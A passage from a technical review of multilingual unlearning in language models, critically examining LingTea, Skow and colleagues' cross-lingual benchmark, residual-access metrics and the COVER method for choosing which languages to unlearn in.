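The probability scores make unlearning look much more effective. With a 3% forget set in Setting 1, LingTea cut the average probability of Gemma's right answers in the learning languages from 100% to 50%, but the model still answered 92% of the questions correctly. The wording of an answer can become less likely without the model losing the fact, and the right word can remain the most likely one even after its probability drops. Studies that report only probabilities may therefore overstate how much unlearning changes the answers a user sees.

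Qwen showed the opposite problem. After unlearning with LingTea on a 3% forget set in Setting 2, only 5.4% of its answers were correct in the learning languages and 4.6% in the held-out ones. Both are below the 10% expected from guessing, so the model seems to have avoided the right answers. Privacy leakage was about +65 in both groups, far above the ideal of 0. On the other two forget-quality measures, lower always counts as better, so LingTea ranked first on both.

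With a 5% forget set, the same Qwen model correctly answered 48.4% of the questions in the learning languages. A larger forget set is harder to remove, but tuning also mattered, since the search chose a learning rate about 2.5 times as high for the 3% run. When scores change this much between settings, it is risky to draw strong conclusions from narrow wins.

#### The reference model in held-out languages

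Four of the seven measures compare KSS with that of the retain-only model:

$$\text{normalized KSS}=\frac{\text{KSS}(f)-\text{KSS}(f_R)}{\text{KSS}(f_R)}$$

where $f$ is the unlearned model and $f_R$ the retain-only model. Zero should mean that unlearning matched the ideal. But Hwang and colleagues trained the retain-only model on the retained facts in the held-out languages too, while the unlearned model had to pick those facts up from the learning languages.

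This makes zero very hard to reach in a held-out language. KSS depends on the model knowing the retained facts as well as having forgotten the others. Before unlearning, Qwen answered only about a quarter of the held-out questions in Setting 2 correctly. Even in the run where LingTea left 4.6% correct answers there, the KSS-ROC based on the judge's verdicts was 29% below the reference. The normalized scores can still rank the methods, but they don't show how far a method is from successful unlearning in a held-out language. A retain-only model with the same four learning languages would be a better reference.

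Hwang and colleagues also checked general ability with TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test. Scores never moved by more than five points, but they started at only 17 to 30 out of 100, so the test could easily miss moderate damage.

#### No consistent effect of script or resources

Each group of held-out languages includes two in the Latin alphabet and two in other scripts, and two high-resource and two low-resource languages. Hwang and colleagues found patterns within individual models and settings, but none that held generally.

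In LingTea's Setting 2 results with a 1% forget set, the probability of the right answers in English and Latvian fell by 40% in both Gemma and Qwen. In Korean and Urdu, it fell by 84% in Gemma but only 27% in Qwen. Resource level made almost no difference in Gemma, but in Qwen the probability fell about twice as much in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones.

This result is surprising because forgetting often failed to cross from one script to another in the translated TOFU experiments. But μ²-Bench keeps every person's name in Latin letters, even in Chinese, Korean and Urdu questions, so the result fits the idea that forgetting carries over when a name's spelling stays the same.

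This supports the idea only indirectly, because μ²-Bench differs from the TOFU experiments in other ways. Its models unlearned in four languages instead of one, and each script group contains only two languages.

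## One language unlearned, 173 others tested

The experiments so far asked questions in at most a dozen languages, and μ²-Bench had too few held-out languages to show any consistent effect of script or resources. Skow and colleagues' benchmark, the Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor, contains 174 combinations of language and script, each counted as one language. Of these, 121 use the Latin alphabet, 20 use Arabic script, 11 use Cyrillic and 7 use Devanagari, while the other 15 use 14 more scripts. Skow and colleagues class 101 of the 174 as low-resource.

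Skow and colleagues used three small models: Tiny Aya Global from Cohere, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta. They made 27 copies of each and trained each copy on the TOFU authors in a different language, which gave 81 models. Each has a matching retain-only model trained without the 20 authors in the forget set. They then made three unlearned versions of each of the 81 models, one each with SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU.

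The unlearning language was always the same as the learning language. This is the easiest case for a developer, because the forget examples are in the only language the model learned the facts in. There were no training examples about the authors and no forget examples in the other 173 languages, so any knowledge of the authors in those languages had spread from the learning language. The experiment can't show how well unlearning in English would remove facts learned in another language, such as Russian.

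### Separating the question from the answer

Most tests in another language change the language of the question and the answer together, but Skow and colleagues also change each separately. For a model taught in Spanish, they can switch only the question to Swahili, only the answer, or both.

The model doesn't write anything in this test. It receives the question and the correct answer, and the score is the average probability it gives to each token of that answer. Skow and colleagues then place the score between two reference points:

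$$R=\frac{p_U-p_O}{p_{FT}-p_O}$$

Here $p_U$ is the unlearned model's score, $p_{FT}$ is the score before unlearning and $p_O$ is the retain-only model's score. The result, $R$, is the residual access. As an invented example, suppose that the score was 0.80 before unlearning and 0.45 after, and that the retain-only model scores 0.10:

$$R=\frac{0.45-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=0.5$$

Half of what the model gained from the forget set is still there.

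The formula is unstable when the model learned little in a language. If the retain-only model scores 0.07 and the fine-tuned model 0.12, a change of 0.01 in the unlearned model's score moves $R$ by 0.2. The filter described earlier, which requires a score of at least 0.10 and a gap of at least 0.05, removes the worst cases but keeps this one.

### Stopping every method at the same point

The result of unlearning depends heavily on when the researcher stops. A method can seem to protect other knowledge because the model hasn't forgotten much yet, or seem thorough because the model has started to produce gibberish. Stopping too early may partly explain why NPO's forgetting spread so little in Farashah and colleagues' ten-language experiment.

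Skow and colleagues save the model at frequent intervals and measure its progress in each unlearning language $\ell$ at each saved point $t$:

$$\text{Progress}_{t,\ell}=\frac{p_{FT,\ell}-p_{t,\ell}}{p_{FT,\ell}-p_{O,\ell}+\epsilon}$$

This is $1-R$, apart from $\epsilon$, a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They keep the first saved version whose progress averages at least 95% over the unlearning languages and is at least 90% in each of them. In the invented example, the run would stop once the score fell to 0.135. If a run had three unlearning languages at 99%, 97% and 89%, the average would be 95%, but the run would continue because one language was below 90%. These 243 runs each have a single unlearning language, so progress in that language must reach 95%.

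The rule adapts one used by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025). In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, they warned that comparing methods at an arbitrary point is misleading, because one method may have forgotten more while another has retained more. They compared forgetting once model utility had dropped to 95% of its starting value. Skow and colleagues instead hold forgetting constant, so damage can vary. Two methods can both reach 95% forgetting in Spanish while doing very different amounts of harm elsewhere, and the single-language results don't include scores for retained facts.

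### How far the facts spread

Before unlearning, Skow and colleagues measured how much teaching raised the probability of the right answers. The last row gives the share of other languages with enough access to study when both question and answer are in that language.

| | Tiny Aya | Qwen | Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning language | +0.85 | +0.84 | +0.76 | +0.82 |
| Only the question translated | +0.49 | +0.47 | +0.45 | +0.47 |
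| Question and answer translated | +0.14 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| Other languages with enough access | 65.3% | 65.5% | 29.6% | 53.5% |

Translating only the question left more than half of the gain, and translating the answer as well left about a tenth. The scoring exaggerates this difference because the model was trained on the untranslated answer word for word and can score well by continuing the memorized sentence, while a translated answer is new to it. Maini and colleagues warned that a trained phrasing can have an inflated probability, so their truth ratio uses a paraphrase. Scoring a reworded answer in the learning language would show how much of the 0.47 comes from memorized wording.

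The gains are also measured against the original model, not the retain-only one, so they include whatever the model learned from the other 180 authors about how TOFU answers usually sound. Still, the answer language clearly matters. When Xiang and colleagues graded written answers by meaning, which avoids the problem of memorized wording, Qwen did far better on German questions if it could reply in English.

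Of the 21 learning languages that Skow and colleagues ranked for all three models, Spanish spread best to other languages in each model. English came sixth for Tiny Aya, ninth for Qwen and tenth for Llama. However, English ranked first as a language to ask in, as long as the answer stayed in the learning language.

Llama's weak spread is not surprising. NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK* lists only eight officially supported languages for Llama 3.2, while Cohere Labs describes Tiny Aya as covering more than 70. On Belebele, a four-option multiple-choice reading test, Llama scored 84% in English but about 25% in Somali and 26% in Igbo, which is about chance. In many of the 173 languages, there was little knowledge to remove. For the Tiny Aya model taught in Armenian, no other language passed the filter.

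### How far the forgetting spread

The next table shows the percentage of access that unlearning removed, averaged over the models. A language counts as cleared if unlearning removed at least 90% of the access when both question and answer were in that language.

| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning language | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
| Only the question translated | 91.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
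| Question and answer translated | 81.8 | 110.5 | 63.5 |
| Other languages cleared | 30.0 | 71.1 | 18.0 |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2 | 26.2 | 75.4 |

All three methods worked well when only the question changed language, but they differed when the answer changed language too. RMU removed everything in the learning language but cleared fewer than one in five of the others, and in the worst language three-quarters of the access remained. Testing only the learning language would have made the three methods look about equal.

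Skow and colleagues write that unlearning blocks fewer than 20% of the alternative routes to a fact as fully as it blocks the learning language. With a 90% threshold, this holds only for RMU, so they may have meant a stricter one.

RMU's poor result may also depend on the layer. Skow and colleagues applied it at the eighth layer of all three models, but Li and colleagues found that RMU's results varied greatly by layer.

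The percentages are also shares of gains that differed in size. When question and answer both changed language, learning raised the probability by only 0.09 on average, so the roughly one third that RMU left is very roughly 0.03. When only the question changed, the gain was 0.47, and the 9% that RMU left is about 0.04. On average, then, similar amounts remained in the two cases. Some languages had larger gains to remove, such as Danish, where Tiny Aya's average gain was 0.30.

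#### Did the languages that learned most also forget most?

Skow and colleagues ranked the other languages once by how much they gained in learning and once by how much they lost in unlearning, then compared the two rankings within each model. When only the question changed, the typical correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. When the answer changed too, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 for SimNPO and gradient difference, and from 0.35 to 0.74 for RMU.

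Some of this agreement is automatic, because both numbers include the score before unlearning. It also says nothing about how complete the forgetting was, as two invented languages show:

| | Before | After | Retain-only | Points lost | Residual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Language B | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0 |

Language A lost nearly three times as much and still kept 43% of its access, while Language B kept none.

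### Removing more than 100%

When question and answer both changed language, gradient difference removed an average of 110.5% of the gap between the original and retain-only models' scores. The unlearned models therefore gave the right answers a lower probability than the retain-only models, which had never seen the authors. For example, if a model scored 0.30 before unlearning and the retain-only model scored 0.10, removing 110.5% of the gap would lower the score to about 0.08, and a score of zero would count as 150%.

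*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports the same tendency in plain gradient ascent, which pushes probabilities below those of a model that never learned the fact. In these runs, the stopping rule limited the problem in the learning language, where removal averaged 99.7%, but it didn't depend on scores in the other 173 languages. If unlearning in Spanish also made the model worse at Swahili generally, the Swahili score could keep falling without ending the run.

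Pushing the probability too low is also a failure. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this over-unlearning in *MUSE* and point out that an abnormally low probability can reveal that the text was once in the training data. It also distorts the average. If one language is at 180% and another is at 40%, the average is 110%, although the probability is far too low in the first and the model still reveals the fact in the second. This is how gradient difference could remove 110.5% on average and still leave 26.2% in the worst language.

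Gradient difference's 71.1% of languages cleared is hard to compare with SimNPO's 30.0%, because the count has no upper limit and so includes languages that score far below the retain-only model. Counting only languages between 90% and 110% would be fairer. In a separate analysis of 70 models, gradient difference left every eligible language at or below the retain-only score for 12 of them. Nine of those 12 were Llama models, which had the least knowledge to remove.

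### The languages that kept the most access

For those same 70 models, Skow and colleagues recorded which other language had the highest residual access after unlearning. These came up most often:

| Method | Language and number of models |
|---|---|
| SimNPO | Kannada 5, North Levantine Arabic 4, Kamba 4, Galician 3, Gujarati 3, Russian 3, Simplified Chinese 3 |
| Gradient difference | North Levantine Arabic 4, Russian 4, Simplified Chinese 4, Wolof 3 |
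| RMU | Russian 27, English 10, Standard Arabic 6, Ta'izzi-Adeni Arabic 4, Simplified Chinese 4 |

Noise may explain much of the scatter in the SimNPO and gradient difference results. The worst language is the maximum of dozens of scores, many of them from languages where the model learned little, so one language will always look bad even if forgetting spread evenly. Under RMU, however, Russian was the worst language in 27 of 70 models, when chance alone would make it the worst in only one or two.

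Skow and colleagues note that most of the difficult languages are low-resource but that Russian and Chinese keep appearing. Chinese was mainly a problem for Qwen, which accounts for 9 of the 11 times Chinese appeared. Qwen is strong in Chinese, and Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning in English removed none of what an earlier Qwen model had learned in Chinese. Russian was the worst language for 15 Llama models, 8 Tiny Aya models and 4 Qwen models under RMU, so no single developer's training data explains it. A developer who can run only a few spot checks should include Russian.

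The translated TOFU experiments suggested that forgetting transfers poorly between scripts, and these counts give that idea some support. Languages not written in the Latin alphabet make up 30% of the benchmark, but among the most frequent worst languages that Skow and colleagues list, they account for 18 of 25 cases with SimNPO, 16 of 27 with gradient difference and 41 of 51 with RMU. However, the published counts leave out rarer cases and don't show which language the model was taught in for each case. The ten cases where English kept the most access might come from models taught in another script, or they might be evidence against the idea.

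### Probabilities and written answers

All of these results measure the probability of a given answer rather than the text a user sees. As the μ²-Bench results showed, the probability of a right answer can fall a long way while the model still gives that answer.

The score can also overstate how readily a model gives the right answer, because the test supplies the beginning of that answer. *Leak@k* (2025) gives an example in which a model became much more confident about the rest of a sensitive answer once it had produced the first token. A model that scores well might therefore rarely start the right answer when a user asks, though a user who asks repeatedly needs it to do so only once.

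Skow and colleagues graded written answers only for models taught in six languages, so nobody knows how often the 81 single-language models would state a fact in Russian or Kannada. A residual access of zero also does not prove that the fact is gone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on the internal activations of unlearned models and found that the methods had mostly suppressed the output. This benchmark tests translations and paraphrases, but not the deliberate recovery attempts that Lizzo and Heck also recommend testing.

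The three models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters. A larger model with better Russian or Swahili would probably pick up more of the facts in those languages, leaving more to remove. But forgetting might also spread further, since Lizzo and Heck saw better transfer in newer models. Repeating even a tenth of the 243 runs on a large model would help show which effect is stronger.

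## Choosing a few languages to unlearn in, and what each added language costs

Unlearning in one language often leaves the facts accessible in others. A natural next step is to add forget examples in more languages, but a developer may not be able to afford all of them. In the second half of their paper, Skow and colleagues ask which few languages to choose and how much adding the others would cost.

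### From one unlearning language to three

Here the models learned the TOFU facts in six languages instead of one. Three models and three sets of languages gave nine fine-tuned models:

- **Script-diverse:** English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese
- **Latin-script:** English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish and Vietnamese
- **Low-resource:** English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili

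Every held-out language in these experiments is therefore one in which the model learned the facts directly.

Skow and colleagues ran SimNPO on all 41 sets of one, two or three of the six languages (6 singles, 15 pairs and 20 trios) for each model. They stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of the access in the languages used for unlearning. The table gives the residual access in the remaining languages, averaged over all sets of each size. The last two columns name the best and worst trios.

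| Set and model | One | Two | Three | Best trio | Worst trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script-diverse, Tiny Aya | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.38 | Arabic, Japanese, Spanish | English, Spanish, Chinese |
| Script-diverse, Qwen | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.37 | Arabic, Japanese, Spanish | English, Spanish, Chinese |
| Script-diverse, Llama | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.52 | English, Arabic, Japanese | English, Russian, Spanish |
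| Latin-script, Tiny Aya | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.17 | English, German, Turkish | English, Indonesian, Vietnamese |
| Latin-script, Qwen | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.31 | English, Swahili, Turkish | Indonesian, Swahili, Vietnamese |
| Latin-script, Llama | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.28 | English, German, Vietnamese | English, Indonesian, Swahili |
| Low-resource, Tiny Aya | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.39 | English, Arabic, Nepali | English, Hausa, Swahili |
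| Low-resource, Qwen | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.36 | Arabic, Nepali, Swahili | Hindi, Nepali, Swahili |
| Low-resource, Llama | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.47 | English, Hausa, Hindi | Arabic, Hindi, Nepali |

Across the nine models, average residual access fell from 0.82 with one unlearning language to 0.59 with two and 0.36 with three, so the third language reduced it about as much as the second.

These numbers come from a single, lucky ordering of the training data. When Skow and colleagues repeated the trios with five orderings, the average trio left between 0.25 and 0.54 across the nine models, in every case more than in the table. The most extreme results weakened the most. Arabic, Nepali and Swahili left only 0.08 in Qwen in the single ordering, but over five orderings no trio for that model averaged below 0.34.

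Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning in more languages removes more knowledge in the languages left out. In the Qwen model that had learned the facts in five languages, forget examples in English, German or Russian alone lowered the Chinese score by only 7 or 8 points from 100, but examples in all three together lowered it by 68. Across the trios they tested, unlearning removed about three-quarters of the score in the two remaining languages, though the results varied a lot between forget sets. Part of the improvement may come from longer training, because each language adds its own forget questions and the runs made a fixed number of passes through the data.

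### The best single languages don't make the best trio

English was the best single unlearning language for eight of the nine models. For the ninth, Tiny Aya with the Latin-script set, Indonesian did better. But English was in six of the nine best trios and also in six of the nine worst, so its success as a single language is a poor guide to whether a trio should include it.

Japanese was the worst single language to unlearn in for all three script-diverse models, but it was in the best trio for each of them. Turkish and Nepali show the same pattern in some of the other models.

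This makes sense because a trio is scored only on the languages it leaves out. If forgetting rarely spreads between Japanese and other languages, Japanese is a poor pivot, but unlearning in other languages also has little effect on it. Including Japanese in the trio solves that problem by unlearning in it directly. A trio of English, Spanish and Chinese leaves out Arabic, Japanese and Russian, and forgetting may spread less easily to those languages.

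Unlearning in two similar languages can also be redundant. Hindi and Nepali, which are related and share a script, were the worst pair for all three low-resource models. In Llama, unlearning in both left 0.93 of the access in the other four languages, which is worse than the average for a single language.

Skow and colleagues tested a strategy of unlearning in the three languages that worked best individually. For the script-diverse Llama model, these were English, Spanish and Chinese. After unlearning, the model fully disclosed the fact in 32.4% of its answers across the six languages, compared with 28.5% for three random control trios. The strategy did no better than the controls for Tiny Aya and slightly better for Qwen.

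The choice matters more for some sets of languages than for others. In the low-resource set, the worst trio left about twice as much access as the best, and the ranking of trios was similar from one ordering to the next (typical correlations of 0.81 to 0.89). In the Latin-script set, the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.45, but the trios differed less, so a bad choice would matter less.

### Does each added language do more damage?

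Skow and colleagues base their claim that unlearning in every language does more damage, both to retained facts and to the model's writing, on this comparison, averaged over the nine models:

| Forget examples in | Fully disclosed the fact | Gibberish | Retain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best trio | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six languages | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

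The first two columns describe the models' written answers to questions about the forgotten authors. Retain damage is the drop in the average probability of correct answers about the other authors, across all six languages.

The figures don't support the claim about retained facts. Unlearning in all six languages damaged those facts almost exactly as much as unlearning in English alone. Only the trio did less damage, and Skow and colleagues chose it from 20 candidates for its good results, subject to a limit on retain damage. This selection would yield a trio with less damage than average even if the number of languages made no difference. The average of all 20 trios would be a fairer comparison.

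The selection also affects the disclosure column. Going from the best trio to all six languages lowers full disclosure by only 5.9 points, but going from an ordinary trio to all six would probably lower it more.

The claim about writing has better support, since gibberish rose more than fivefold between unlearning in English only and unlearning in all six languages. But the gibberish was in answers about authors the model was supposed to forget, so it doesn't show that the model's ordinary Arabic or Hausa got worse. A garbled answer about those authors does withhold the information, but clumsily, and it may reveal to a user that something was removed.

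Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning in more languages did not further lower scores on retained facts. In the model that had learned five languages, unlearning in one language lowered the retained scores by an average of 1.2 to 1.8 points across the query languages, while unlearning in all five lowered them by 1 point. Their test was gentler because the forget set covered two authors instead of twenty. They also drew ten retain examples for every forget example, so each added language came with more examples that protected the retained facts.

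Lizzo and Heck found mixed results. When they removed facts from Llama 4 in every language version except English, its English utility was 0.683, compared with 0.675 after unlearning in Spanish alone. With the same approach, Aya 23's English utility was 0.485, compared with 0.516 after unlearning in Italian alone.

None of these experiments shows that retained knowledge steadily declines as developers add languages. The clearest drawback is that answers about the forgotten facts contain more gibberish, but only one group measured this.

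### How COVER chooses the languages

Skow and colleagues propose COVER (coverage-guided source selection for multilingual erasure) to find a good set of languages without trying every combination. It estimates how well unlearning in each possible set would carry over to the other languages. It uses only harmless questions from the retain set in every candidate language and needs no forget examples.

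COVER assumes that forgetting will spread between two languages if the model represents the same question similarly in both. Farashah and colleagues had looked for predictors of this spread in published measures of the distance between languages, but COVER uses the model's internal representations.

**Similarity margins.** The model reads each calibration question in every language, and COVER records the activations at the last token of the prompt in every layer. For a question $i$ in language $s$ and a question $j$ in language $t$, let $a_{s,t}(i,j)$ be the cosine similarity of their activations, averaged over the layers. The margin is

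$$\delta_{s\to t}(i)=a_{s,t}(i,i)-\max_{j\neq i}a_{s,t}(i,j)$$

The first term compares a question with its own translation, and the second compares it with the most similar *other* question in that language. If an English question has a similarity of 0.90 with its Hindi translation and 0.84 with the most similar other Hindi question, the margin is 0.06. The subtraction matters because unrelated questions can also have very similar activations, so 0.90 means little by itself.

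The margin from language $s$ to language $t$, $M_{s\to t}$, is the average over the questions in two separate calibration sets. For TOFU, each set has 100 questions.

**Coverage.** For a set $S$ of unlearning languages, each held-out language $t$ gets the margin from whichever language in $S$ is closest to it. The score of the set is the average over the held-out languages $T$:

$$c_t(S)=\max_{s\in S}M_{s\to t},\qquad F(S)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}c_t(S)$$

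An invented example with four languages shows why this can favor a different set from the best single languages:

| Margin from | To English | To Spanish | To Japanese | To Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.060 |
| Spanish | 0.10 | – | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.053 |
| Japanese | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | 0.08 | 0.050 |
| Chinese | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | – | 0.050 |

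English and Spanish have the highest averages, but choosing that pair gives Japanese and Chinese a coverage of 0.04 each. Choosing English and Japanese gives Spanish 0.10 and Chinese 0.08, an average of 0.09.

**The learned ranking.** Choosing the set with the highest $F(S)$ is what Skow and colleagues call fixed coverage. The full version of COVER learns from past unlearning runs how much weight to give six features of a set:

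1. the average coverage of the held-out languages
2. the lowest coverage of any held-out language
3. how much coverage varies between them
4. the average margin over all pairs of an unlearning and a held-out language
5. the lowest margin of any such pair
6. the average of the two best margins for each held-out language

The score is a weighted sum of these features. Training compares two trios from the same model at a time and adjusts the weights so that the trio that left less access scores higher. The training data were the results for all 20 trios in each of the nine models.

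### How well COVER works

Skow and colleagues tested COVER on two new groups of 20 TOFU authors, A and B, using the low-resource languages. The table gives the percentage of access left in the three held-out languages. "Earlier best" reuses the trio of languages that worked best for a previous forget set. "Search" picks the best trio from four training orderings on the new forget set and tests it on a fifth ordering.

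| Model and forget set | Average trio | Earlier best | COVER | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, A | 39.2 | 32.2 | 28.5 | 28.7 |
| Tiny Aya, B | 36.6 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen, A | 49.9 | 44.3 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen, B | 47.1 | 42.7 | 40.9 | 41.3 |
| Llama, A | 48.7 | 37.4 | 44.9 | 39.4 |
| Llama, B | 49.9 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 40.7 |

Unlearning in the three languages COVER chose left 7.8% to 27.3% less access to the material meant to be forgotten than unlearning in the average trio. For Tiny Aya and Qwen, COVER did about as well as the search, which takes 80 unlearning runs for each choice, even though COVER uses only harmless questions.

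COVER did less well for Llama. On forget set A, reusing the earlier best trio of languages reduced access three times as much as COVER did, and on B the two were tied. COVER's result on A also varied so much between orderings that it probably did worse than an average trio in some of them. A developer who has already searched for a good trio for one deletion request may do well to reuse it for later ones.

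In these tests, the learned ranking gave the same trios as fixed coverage for Tiny Aya and Qwen, and only slightly better ones for Llama.

The choice of languages mattered much more on LUME, a benchmark of invented short stories and biographies with personal details. For Qwen, the learned ranking chose English, Japanese and Russian, the best of the 20 trios in both training runs. Access in the held-out languages was 21.3% lower than for the average trio, while fixed coverage lowered it by 3.9%. This is strong evidence for the ranking, but it comes from only one forget set and one model.

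All these tests used models and languages similar to those in the ranking's training data. The TOFU tests changed only the authors, so they don't show whether COVER would work for a new model family or for 50 languages.

#### Real news articles

The gains were smaller on the LORELEI news documents with human translations. When the prompt came from the beginning of an article, COVER lowered access in the held-out languages by 6.1% for Tiny Aya and 2.6% for Qwen. With prompts from the middle of an article, the reductions were 2.0% and 0.9%.

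These percentages also show how poorly forgetting spread to other languages on this material, and better language selection barely helps when so little of it spreads. COVER's improvement for Tiny Aya was 4.6 points, so the average choice of languages must have left about 75% of the access. The same calculation for Qwen gives almost 90%.

But the models' continuations of articles they should have remembered matched the originals less closely, by 5.6 points on the chrF++ text-overlap score for Tiny Aya and 1.8 for Qwen.

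#### What users would see

Skow and colleagues compared the answers that the script-diverse models wrote after unlearning in COVER's trio with those they wrote after unlearning in the three random controls. Full disclosure across all six languages fell from 29.4% to 25.6% for Tiny Aya, from 27.3% to 25.2% for Qwen and from 28.5% to 25.7% for Llama.

These gains are modest, and about half of the answers still disclosed at least part of the fact. The true share may be higher, because in a separate check the language model that judged the answers found at least partial disclosure about 11 points less often than a human rater did. Their rates were much closer for full disclosure.

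Developers can also change the unlearning method, not just the choice of languages. The tests of COVER all used one method, SimNPO. Hwang and colleagues kept the unlearning languages fixed and varied the method. LingTea's average lead over its strongest competitor was nearly twice as large in held-out languages as in learning languages.

### Giving some languages more weight

COVER treats the chosen languages equally during unlearning. Skow and colleagues also tried an optional variant that gives each language its own weight in the forget loss.

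Their weights come from gradients, which show how the model's parameters would need to change to make an answer more or less likely. If the gradients for a fact in Arabic and in Russian point in similar directions, an update that removes the Arabic version should also affect the Russian one. They measure this on harmless calibration examples:

$$C_{s,t}=\frac{1}{nB}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\max\big(0,\cos(g_{i,s,b},\,g_{i,t,b})\big)$$

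Here $g_{i,s,b}$ is the gradient for example $i$ in language $s$ at layer $b$, and there are $n$ examples and $B$ layers. The weights $\pi_s$ then maximize the total for whichever held-out language gets the least:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{t\in T}\;\sum_{s\in S}\pi_s C_{s,t}$$

The weights add up to 1, and each must be between 0.20 and 0.45. Suppose the unlearning languages are English, Arabic and Japanese, and that their gradient similarities are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 with Russian and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30 with Chinese. Equal weights give a weighted similarity of 0.20 for Russian and 0.17 for Chinese. The best weights are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, which give 0.19 for both, slightly lowering Russian's similarity to raise that of Chinese, the weaker case. Training then multiplies each weight by three, so Japanese forget examples count 1.35 times as much as usual and Arabic ones 0.6 times.

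The results over all six languages differed greatly between models:

| Model and unlearning languages | Weights | Full disclosure | Gibberish | Retained facts answered fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: English, Arabic, Chinese | Equal | 34.4% | 0.6% | 80.6% |
| | From gradients | 25.7% | 0.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen: English, Arabic, Japanese | Equal | 34.3% | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| | From gradients | 29.6% | 3.9% | 83.8% |
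| | Arabic and Japanese swapped | 30.9% | 2.2% | 85.0% |
| | More weight on English | 31.7% | 3.1% | 80.7% |
| Llama: English, Arabic, Japanese | Equal | 31.8% | 5.7% | 85.8% |
| | From gradients | 26.3% | 18.5% | 87.3% |

In the first Qwen result, disclosure fell by almost 9 points, and the other two measures improved slightly. Disclosure fell just as much in the three held-out languages, from 39.0% to 29.6%.

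Llama had a similar drop in disclosure but produced three times as much gibberish, mostly in the unlearning languages. The gibberish rate averaged 18.5% across all six languages and 6.4% in the held-out languages, which implies that nearly a third of the answers in English, Arabic and Japanese were gibberish.

The most informative control swapped the Arabic and Japanese weights. It kept about 70% of the reduction in disclosure, with less gibberish and better recall of retained facts. If the gradient-based weights had been right for each language, the swap should have removed most of the benefit. Putting extra weight on English also helped. Much of the improvement may therefore come from unequal weights in general, or from a suitable weight for English, which the swap left unchanged. The swap would also change little if the Arabic and Japanese weights were already similar.

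Skow and colleagues ran this control only for the second Qwen set, so it can't explain the larger gain in the first. They conclude that weighting is promising but that no single rule works across models.

### Counting the work

A TOFU forget set of 20 authors has 400 questions and answers, so each added language requires 400 translated pairs. For the six-language models, the options compare as follows:

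| Approach | Translated forget pairs | Trial unlearning runs |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0 | 0 |
| COVER, three languages | 800 to 1,200 | 0 |
| Three best single languages | 2,000 | 18 |
| Try all 41 sets once | 2,000 | 41 |
| All six languages | 2,000 | 0 |

COVER needs 800 pairs if it picks English and 1,200 if it doesn't. The single-language strategy needs 18 trial runs, one for each combination of six languages and three training orderings, and these must be repeated for every model and deletion request. Both strategies that rely on trial runs need the forget set in all six languages, so they save no translation, and a developer who already has those translations could simply use them for unlearning.

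The table leaves out some of the work COVER requires. Fitting its ranking took the results of 900 unlearning runs (20 trios, five orderings and nine models), although a developer could reuse the ranking afterward. COVER also needs 200 calibration questions in all the candidate languages. In these experiments the translations already existed, because the models had learned the retained facts in all six languages. A developer without them would need up to 1,000 more translations, which would cancel most or all of the savings on the first request. The savings would come from later requests, which can use the same calibration questions.

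The case for choosing languages carefully is much stronger with 174 languages than with six. Translating 400 pairs from English into the other 173 would take 69,200 translations. COVER could score all 862,924 possible trios with simple arithmetic once it had the margins, but Skow and colleagues didn't test it at that scale. Unlearning in three languages would probably leave much more access if it had to cover 171 others instead of three.

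Computing time is a weaker reason to limit the number of languages. The runs with all six languages met the stopping rule after only 75 to 125 updates of 16 examples each. Even the longest run therefore used at most 2,000 forget examples, fewer than the 2,400 available. Since the models reached the target before seeing every fact in every language, a developer might not need to translate the whole forget set into each one. Spreading 400 facts evenly over six languages, including the original, would take only about 333 translations, fewer than the 400 needed to add one full language. Lu and Koehn's mixed forget set split its examples between two languages in a similar way.

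## When forgetting should stay within one language

For some requests, it might be right for a fact to survive in other languages, which until now has counted as a failure. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Pengyang Shao and colleagues test unlearning against two opposite goals. In global forgetting, unlearning a fact in one language should make it inaccessible in every language. In language-limited forgetting, the model should lose the fact only in the language used for unlearning and still give it in all the others.

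### Why limit forgetting to one language?

Shao and colleagues assign a language to each topic for language-limited forgetting, because an event may matter mainly to that language's speakers. They give a reason for each choice, in a category such as law, culture, public safety, diplomacy or public debate. Reviewers who knew the region checked how far each event's legal or social effects reached, and the team dropped topics without a clear boundary.

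They call language-limited forgetting a stress test of control. They don't present these choices as legal judgments or claim that the forgetting deletes anything. That caution is justified because languages don't match legal jurisdictions. Arabic alone is an official language in more than 20 countries, and anyone with a translation tool could ask in English instead. The test is still useful because a developer who can't confine forgetting to one language doesn't control how far it spreads.

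### Matched facts in ten languages

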